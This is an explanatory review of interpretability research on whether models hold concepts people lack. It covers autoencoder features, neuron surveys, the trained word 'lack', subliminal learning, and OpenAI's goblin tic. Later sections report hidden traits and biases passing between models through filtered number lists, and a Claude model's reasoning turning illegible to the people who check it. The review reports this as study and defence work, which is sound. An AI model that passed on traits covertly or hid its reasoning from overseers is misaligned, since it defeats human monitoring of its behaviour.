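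Absorption is harder to notice because it leaves a feature that looks almost right. Suppose a model uses one direction, s, for words that begin with S, and a perpendicular direction, w, for the word "short", each of length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + w. An autoencoder could represent this activation with separate features for s and w, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. It could also replace w with the direction halfway between the two, (s + w)/√2, and produce the same activation from that single feature with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training usually penalises total strength, which favours the second option. The feature for words that begin with S then does not activate on "short".

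This feature responds to "sun", "silver" and "shore" but not to "short". In this example, the autoencoder causes the gap, so the feature looks like a category no person would use even though the model's own category is ordinary.

Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also end up with partly different features if their training starts from different random numbers, because many different lists of features can reconstruct the activations about equally well. Anthropic's summary reports that features were largely universal between different models, which suggests that many of them reflect something real. But when a strange feature turns up in one run, the first check is whether a second run finds it too.

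Autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reports that when researchers replaced a layer's real activations with the reconstruction from one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that most papers understated the damage by reporting the raw change in prediction error, although an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than an equal increase from 4.5 to 5.0. The unexplained part may be mostly noise that happens to matter for prediction. It may also contain whatever doesn't fit the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, including any concepts stored in some other way. A survey of the extracted features would miss those concepts.

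There is recent evidence against the assumption that directions always stand for concepts. If they did, adding more of one direction should give more of the same effect. But in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one behaviour, but whose sum produced an unrelated third. Because these vectors were trained to behave this way, they don't show how models normally use directions. Hewitt replies that nobody has given a good reason to consider the directions from sparse autoencoders more natural.

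### Labels for untrained models

A label can also predict a feature's activity very well even when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the learned parameters replaced by random numbers. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

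For the larger models, the trained and random versions had similar scores. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. The scores then fell close to chance, which shows that the test can give low scores.

The control suggests why random models do so well. The word "Tuesday" has the same embedding every time it appears, and random layers, like trained ones, process the same input in the same way. Activations for "Tuesday" therefore remain similar to one another and different from those for other words. An autoencoder can find a feature for them, and the label "the word Tuesday" will predict when that feature is active almost perfectly, even though the random model hasn't learned a concept of Tuesday.

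Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature in random and trained models. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained model, they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent something more abstract than individual words. The overall label scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing features with those from a random model.

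Other methods can fail in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses that gave plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

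A list of features with sensible human labels is weak evidence that a trained model shares our concepts, because even a model with random weights can yield such a list.

### The case that neurons were readable all along

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that the field was wrong to abandon neurons. Cammarata had helped establish the case for superposition by co-authoring a 2020 paper on neurons in the image model InceptionV1, but now attributes neurons' apparent disorder mostly to weak tools and design faults in early networks.

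The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata's team re-examined it, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. The old method generated an artificial image that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, but InceptionV1's training images included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the results. Using a method that kept closer to real images, the team found that the neuron detects V shapes, such as the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round objects push its activation in the opposite direction.

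This explanation is better than one that covers only cats and cars, because it also predicts the neuron's response to other images. It implies that the neuron represents a V shape, a concept people already have, and had been mislabeled as a grouping alien to them.

Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons. 高 reports that the team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The remaining neurons covered broader categories. One neuron for curves and loops replaced about ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle. If superposition were the normal response to a shortage, each neuron should have responded to a mix of unrelated features instead.

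This is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' example, in which the neuron combined two unrelated features, because their four features each predicted a different token, so no pair was more closely related than any other. If A and B predicted the same token, a neuron for A and B would reduce the error to 0.35, while one for A and C would leave it at 0.69. A network that has to combine features therefore does best by combining those with similar consequences, when there are any.

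Cammarata's main evidence on language models is a preliminary survey of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The survey counts each neuron as two poles, one for positive and one for negative values, because the two can mean different things. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

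The rise from 2% to 90% is partly due to a change in what researchers measured. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion paper that Goodfire published in November, used yet another test on a different model. The table compares the studies.

| Survey | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Activity guessed from the label correlates at 0.8 or more with the real activity | About 0.3% of neurons |
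| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Rater's score for how understandable a neuron is, up to 14 | Median neuron scored 0 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | The neuron pole has one main job, allowing for related offshoots | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Label distinguishes texts that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on definitions. It falls if researchers count weak activity. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Software mistakes can also make the figure too low. The software at first attributed some unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and did not consider that the next word was "boat". The essay included a single figure only because early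 readers wanted one, and Cammarata considers it less important than why a neuron responds to several things.

Qwen3-32B has well over a million neurons, so the unexplained 2 to 4% would be tens of thousands of poles. Some may be unexplained because of further mistakes by the tool, but if the model has concepts that people can't understand, they are most likely to be among these poles.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

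Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to recursive generalization, the tendency of a neuron to develop new responses from its existing ones during training, much as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

"Diy" contains "iy" and is short for "do it yourself", but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". Someone who saw only those two would call the neuron polysemantic, even though each step in how it developed is easy to follow.

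People can explain groupings that they don't use. No one sorts text into a group that contains "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", and no language has a word for that group. Cammarata's survey would still count such a neuron as having one main job if its offshoots seemed small and related. The 90% therefore estimates the share of neuron poles that people can make sense of, which may be much higher than the share that match human categories.

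Human word meanings grow through similar chains. "Mouse" came to mean a computer device because early ones were small and had a tail-like cable. People keep this meaning separate from the rodent and use context to choose between the two. Whether a model does the same depends on how later layers use the neuron. If they respond differently to "iy" and "do it yourself", using other neurons to tell which one is present, the model has two concepts that share a neuron. Otherwise, it has one concept that people lack.

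Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components in their model activate a neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped a neuron's activity into modes, each with its own pattern of connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. People can easily link the two, since "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters and Colorado has tornadoes, but they could link Colorado to "ski" or "Spanish" almost as easily. People can connect almost any two things in a few steps, which is a weakness of recursive generalization as an explanation. The explanation is more convincing when researchers see the steps appear one after another during training, as Cammarata reports. It would be more convincing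 still if people who knew the first few steps could predict the next one.

A neuron may also go unexplained because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a unit whose value goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, a measure of disorder in physics, so the unit represents a single concept. An observer who knew about temperature but not entropy would wrongly conclude that the unit was polysemantic. Physicists took a long time to discover entropy, but people can learn it, and the same may be true of the concepts behind some of the neurons that Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand.

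### What neurons add to the output

Most surveys label a neuron by the text that activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what a neuron adds to the running total. They read its fixed vector with the Jacobian lens, which finds the words an activation tends to make the model say later.

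One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes "John" more likely in both a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Some neurons group words by what tends to follow them, which puts "love" with "hate" and "enjoy" with "dislike". Grouping John the Ripper, a password tool, with John the Evangelist is similar. The two share nothing that matters to most people, but a group of things called John is easy to understand. Surveys that examine only the input will tend to make such neurons seem more alien than they are.

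In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in January that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as the features from sparse autoencoders do. Researchers may therefore not need autoencoders to trace a behaviour to a small number of parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

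### Disagreements over the neuron results

Some researchers question whether neurons are the right units. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic wrote that each neuron contributes to several features, and that its contribution depends on the context. They also wrote that, even with perfect features, everything a layer computes would have to pass through the running total, where unrelated features may interfere with each other.

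Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the running total but not in the neurons, because every layer writes to the running total, which gives it much more need for compression, and because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons, and sparse autoencoders can still address a real problem in the running total, where researchers often apply them.

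The companion paper's evidence that only a few neurons matter at a time has also drawn criticism. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of these groups. For each token, they switched off the least active 92.2% of neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

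inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this calculation leaves out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. The post also measured how many neurons 23 open models need in order to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 for every token. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to find out what a model was doing with one word. Methods that translate a whole activation into text, such as natural language autoencoders, avoid this problem. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90% figure but hadn't published it by the end of November 2026.

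The 95% accuracy in the companion paper also comes from a fairly easy comparison. A label only has to name the right topic to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. It could still be wrong about whether the neuron responds to Utah, or to the Colorado River outside the state. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activity that another model had simulated from the label. For strong activity, this undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind could undo. They also used the labels to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection, so the labels capture much of what the neurons respond to.

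All these results depend on which texts researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the purpose of interpretability is to predict what models will do in new situations, and asks how accurate the labels remain on unusual inputs. The suggested inputs include gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and glitch tokens, which make models behave erratically. Human categories are good predictors of what comes next in ordinary text, so a survey based on such text is likely to find units that fit those categories. A neuron with a sensible label may respond quite differently to text that no person would write.

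## Experiments on words and numbers that mean something only to models

In 2025, researchers found two kinds of input that affect models in ways a reader would be unlikely to guess. One is an ordinary English word that a model gave as a synonym for a word it had just learned. The other is a list of numbers that can pass a preference for owls from one model to another.

### Teaching a model a new word

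Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed in their position paper using new words to share concepts between people and models. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*.

The researchers froze all of Gemma's parameters, added one token to its vocabulary, and trained only that token's embedding, which began as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single". To produce the training data, a stronger model answered 700 questions three times each in a particular manner, such as in a single sentence. Every question in training ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap. Training made the single-sentence answers more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to Gemma's usual long ones.

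Next, the researchers asked Gemma what the new word meant, a step they call self-verbalization. Gemma had no definition to go on and might have made something up, so they checked its replies with a plug-in evaluation. They put Gemma's own synonym or description into the prompt in place of the new word, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. (*Concept Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, which trains the embedding on definitions of a concept.)

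The best-known result came from an informal experiment with the word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it made up a claim that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" along with "no", "absence" and "void". The researchers thought "lack" was a failure until they tried it. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences with no added request, and 15.8 when the question ended with "Give me a lack answer." The same request reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4, although Gemini had never encountered the new word. When asked for a "lack answer", Gemma gave "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." as its recipe for tiramisu, and a third Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave a terse recipe.

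Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that changes a model's behaviour much as a given concept does, though people see no link in meaning. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, "lack" reproduced the curt tone of answers prompted by the new word better than an explicit request for a single sentence did.

### How well the descriptions work

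The researchers trained words for seven kinds of answer. They scored each word or description by how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples:

score = (result − usual result) / (training examples − usual result).

The training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2 sentences and the trained word produced 1.9, so its score is (1.9 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 98%. By the same formula, "lack" scores 65%.

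| Kind of answer | Trained word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

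The trained words clearly work. Putting ten examples in Gemma's prompt instead closed only 46% of the gap on average for the last five kinds of answer. The synonyms are much weaker, and a good part of their average comes from "statement", which closes 86% of the gap for single sentences. Without that result, the average for first synonyms drops from 25% to 15%. A person might also take "a statement answer" to mean one sentence, so "statement" is a poor example of a synonym that works only for models.

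The long descriptions are partly the work of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini turn the replies into a single instruction. Those replies often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. For the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma described such answers as containing "a single, focused thought", in replies that were themselves full of "like". Gemini's instruction mentioned both the focused thought and the frequent "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini got the frequent "like" from the style of the replies.

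A description can also score well without being accurate. The training examples of wrong answers came from a model told to get the facts wrong or make some other serious mistake. Gemini's instruction instead asks for random words, misspellings and strings of characters. It scored 127% because another model judged the resulting answers to be even more wrong than the training examples.

### The missing control

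Hewitt and colleagues don't report trying arbitrary words, so we don't know how often "Give me a … answer" shortens a reply whatever word fills the gap. Some of the other words Gemma suggested for single-sentence answers can serve as rough controls, though they weren't chosen at random. Replies still averaged 42.8 sentences with "record" and 37.1 with "citation", so the phrase alone isn't enough. But "text" cut the average to 17.7, almost as far as "lack" did.

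A proper control would test a few hundred common words in the same sentence. It would also give the request to people, who might well leave things out if asked to write a "lack answer". The experiment shows that "lack" shortens answers in a few Google models, which surprised the researchers. Without these controls, we can't tell whether "lack" is unusual among English words or whether people would respond to it differently.

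The embeddings' starting points may explain some of the stranger synonyms. For the word trained on frequent use of "like", Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The embedding had started from "single", and none of these synonyms closed more than 5% of the gap. The synonyms for the wrong-answer word, such as "small" and "tiny", could also come from its starting point. The single-sentence word started from "accurate", and in one reply Gemma offered an example of an "accurate" answer, "as you requested". Training changed the embedding enough to alter Gemma's behaviour, but Gemma's description of the word still partly reflected the old meaning.

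Ordinary words can also fail to have the expected effect. People naturally use "detailed" and "comprehensive" to ask for a longer answer, but Gemma's answers to such requests were no longer than its usual 778 words. So Gemma's response to a single word in this odd sentence is only a rough guide to what the word means to it.

Another experiment comes closer to a concept that people lack. The researchers trained a word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer, a property that nobody can see by reading. With this word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. Much of this effect may come from brevity, since the word also made 63% of answers short, and a word trained for short answers produced the property in 72% of cases.

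Requests for answers with many numbers better separate the property from brevity, because such answers are rarely short. Adding the probability word to the request raised the share of answers with the property from 10% to 24%, while the share of short answers stayed at about 4 to 5%. Gemma therefore seems to have learned something besides brevity. However, fewer answers met the requirement for numbers when the word was added, which may have made the property easier to achieve.

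### Numbers that pass on a preference

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect with numbers in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

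How often this happens depends heavily on the training method. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each large parameter matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its rank is their shorter dimension. A full correction to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix would have 16 million trainable numbers, while a rank-1 correction has 8,000.

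Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters, so they called it an artefact of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the peak at middle ranks to the use of one learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned it separately, the lowest ranks passed on the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, and a fully trained student 3%. With 500,000 lists, full training passed on the preference strongly as well. (They chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is nearer to a maximum than to a typical result.)

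Feng and colleagues suggest that these conditions favour simple solutions. A student with many free parameters can memorise a small set of lists one by one. A more restricted student, or one with too many lists to memorise, does better by finding one simple change that helps with all of them, such as becoming more like a cat lover.

The effect also depends on the context. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. Every training example began with Qwen's standard instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…"). The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training. In similar experiments with cats and eagles, switching off the correction only at the tokens for "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

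### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student that started from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on counting tests. A student that started from Nemotron scored 9.5%, while a Nemotron student trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model scored 9.3%. Direct training on counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

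*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how number lists can make a student model talk about cats without needing to contain a hidden message. If they contained one in a code that all models share, a different model should be able to pick it up. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's activations. This vector makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes the numbers it writes, because the same activations affect both. The student learns to imitate the changed numbers, and the easiest way to do so is to add the same vector to its own activations, which makes it talk about cats too.

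A simplified example with invented values shows why this works only for the same model. Suppose each activation is two numbers. Adding a vector to it changes a token's score by the vector's first number times the token's first weight, plus the vector's second number times the token's second weight.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for cats | (1, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Weights for the token "7" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
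| Weights for the token "4" | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The teacher is model A with its cat vector (1, 2) added. This raises the score of "7" by 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and the score of "4" by 1 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = 1. A student that starts as model A must find a vector (x, y) with the same effects, so x = 1 and −x + y = 1. The only solution is (1, 2), which is model A's cat vector. For a student that starts as model B, the equations are y = 1 and x + y = 1, and the solution is (0, 1). This vector reproduces the numbers equally well but is perpendicular to model B's cat vector.

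Blank and colleagues tested the explanation on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly acquired the preference. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the effect. Vectors from Qwen also helped Qwen predict the numbers that a Qwen teacher had written, but vectors for the same traits from another model, OLMo, made OLMo worse at predicting those numbers. The instructions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced vectors that didn't change the model's favourite animal, and students didn't pick up preferences for those animals either.

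Blank and colleagues also concluded that subliminal learning needs LoRA and an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately. Feng and colleagues contradicted both claims by showing that, with enough data, it also works with full training of all parameters or with a simpler optimiser. The explanation doesn't depend on either claim, but it may be incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained a single vector directly on letter counting, and it scored 48.8%, below the student's 59.8%. On texts with more letters to count than any in the teacher's training, the student scored 11.1% and the vector scored zero.

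### Concept or accident

In the animal experiments, students mostly acquire a familiar concept from their teachers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared the changes in students' parameters with directions for 12,688 English words. For 24 of 30 students, the best match was the exact name of the teacher's favourite animal or colour. The exceptions were the students of teachers that favoured cats, whose best match was "kitten", and one student of a teacher that favoured teal, whose best match was "turquoise". Training on numbers affected more than the word, since the students also represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like pictures of the teacher's favourite.

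However, students do not always learn their teacher's preference. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. These students seem to have learned to mention cats whether their teacher loved or hated them. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students of a crimson-loving teacher named as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher. Most researchers have tested only teachers that love something, and both results would look like a learned preference in such a test.

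The link between cats and particular numbers, by contrast, looks like an accident of one model's parameters. People have accidental associations too, but no model needs to group cats with certain numbers to make sense of either. The same process works even when there is no concept to pass on. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, and the students learned those too, without acquiring any recognisable trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to imitate a small network whose random parameters define a rule for turning four numbers into four others. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated word lists and answers partly learned the rule (R² of 0.38, against 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best straight-line formula). This worked only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A student trained on the text alone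 learned to reply with four numbers, but not which ones.

Researchers can sometimes recover a hidden phrase from the numbers. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave teacher models a bias by adding a vector trained to produce a phrase, then had them write lists of numbers. They then trained a new vector on the lists alone, and it closely matched the original. With this vector added, one model answered neutral questions such as "Who are you?" by saying that Barack Obama was the CEO of Apple, which was the hidden phrase. Other results were less exact, such as a vector for "I hate immigrants" that produced hatred of Chinese people. They also report that the method failed in early tests with teachers that had received their bias as an instruction, so it can't yet decode the usual kind of subliminal data.

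Numbers can sometimes affect a model directly, much as "lack" does. Amjith and colleagues describe earlier research in which putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favour owls. Testing such a link in other models helps to show where it comes from. If it is an accident of one model's parameters, it should work only in that model and closely related models, but if it works in many unrelated models, it probably comes from the language they all learned.

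A related effect, phantom transfer, fits this pattern. The student learns from the teacher's ordinary written answers, after a filter has removed every mention of the teacher's favourite. Preferences pass between different models this way, but Feng and colleagues report that the answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which people can often spot. They also found weak transfer between different models with numbers alone, which is an exception to the pattern. "Lack" has shortened answers in three models, all from Google. If it did the same in unrelated models, the simplest explanation would be its English meaning, an absence of something.

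## Odd categories and wording in deployed systems

The experiments with "lack" and with lists of numbers began with inputs that researchers chose. In widely used products, an investigation usually begins when someone notices that a model keeps using a strange word or writes in a strange way. The developer then has to work out why.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by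 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

The habit was much more noticeable in GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as responses without that personality. If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

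The Nerdy instructions explained part of this, but mentions had also grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It took answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been close to 50%. However, an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the same answer again would have tested whether it did.

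The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A fixed increase in a word's score could have this effect. A model gives every possible next token a score, and adding 1 to the score of a rare token makes it about 2.7 times as likely in any context. A word's frequency would then rise from 10 to about 27 per 1,000 Nerdy responses, and from 10 to about 27 per 100,000 other responses. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for later training. Many of the examples prepared for GPT-5.5 contained goblins and gremlins.

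OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

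### What a goblin shares with a pigeon

When OpenAI looked for similar words, it found that the model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, presumably because those conversations were about frogs. The list is odd because it mixes creatures from folklore (goblins, gremlins, trolls and ogres) with animals that live in cities (raccoons and pigeons), but leaves out frogs.

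The model may have learned to group these words by tone. The creatures are all slightly disreputable and, at least in a joke, more comic than frightening, and any of them would do as a playful name for a minor nuisance. Engineers, for example, have blamed machine faults on gremlins since at least the Second World War. A reward for playful writing would then favour the whole group, including members that never appeared in a rewarded answer.

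Alternatively, the model may have acquired several separate habits. Some highly rewarded answers would have happened to contain "goblin" and others "raccoon", and training would have made each word more likely separately. The only link between the words would be that the same reward favoured them all. OpenAI calls the goblin mentions a "lexical tic", which fits this explanation better, but its published audit of the reward covers only "goblin" and "gremlin".

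The frogs don't settle whether the model grouped the creatures by tone. They are comic too, so such a grouping should probably include them, but a common word's many ordinary uses can hide a habit of overusing it. Suppose training added 100 playful mentions of each creature, and users' questions already led to 20 mentions of ogres and 900 of frogs. Then 83% of the ogre mentions would be out of place but only 10% of the frog mentions, although the model had treated both alike. Pigeons make this explanation less convincing, because they must also come up often in ordinary conversation. The number of playful uses that training added for each word would help test the explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

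We also can't tell much from the different increases for "goblin" and "gremlin". If "gremlin" was originally 3.4 times as common, a 175% increase in "goblin" and a 52% increase in "gremlin" would add about the same number of mentions.

The group may also seem limited to creatures because of how people searched for it. Anyone looking for more words like "goblin" is likely to look for creatures. A model that grouped words by tone might also overuse "duct tape" or "spaghetti" as metaphors for bad code, and a list of creatures would leave those out. The grouping might also come mainly from the system that calculated the reward, while the model learned only which words were rewarded.

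Measurements inside the model could show whether it groups the creatures by tone or has a separate habit for each word. Researchers could average the activations from just before the model writes a playful "goblin" or "gremlin", subtract the average from similar points where it used an ordinary word, and steer the model with the resulting direction. If the model groups the creatures by tone, adding this direction should also produce more raccoons and pigeons, which weren't used to find it, and removing it should make all of them rarer. If the habits are separate, the direction should mainly affect goblins and gremlins. The same test would show whether frogs belong to the group if researchers counted frogs in jokes separately from frogs in answers about ponds.

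They should then repeat the test on a copy of the model saved before the Nerdy training. If the same direction already produced the same creatures, the model had learned from human writing that these words are alike in tone, and the reward only made it use them more. A direction that appeared during reward training would more likely be the model's own grouping. OpenAI's published evidence consists of word counts, reward scores and searches of training data, which can't distinguish these cases.

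Even if the model does group the creatures by tone, that concept has a human counterpart. People have no common word for the category, but they can tell what fits. Most English speakers, for example, would probably say that a possum belongs with the goblins more than a swan does.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers read this text to check what a model is doing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some of the model's reasoning had become illegible.

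Anthropic found the problem when it used older Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across the model's training. In a few reinforcement learning environments, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long attempts at a task. The problem was worst in a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in understandable language, but in most attempts with long reasoning, its language gradually became incomprehensible. It typically went back to ordinary language shortly before using a tool or answering a person.

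The problem is milder outside such environments. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as generally denser and more telegraphic than that of earlier models, with passages that are almost completely illegible only on rare occasions. Another Claude model scored the reasoning in about 2,900 simulated test sessions for text that was hard to follow and unlike human writing, and Mythos 5 scored clearly worse than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. People who tried the model before its release also complained that the writing it showed them was difficult to follow in places.

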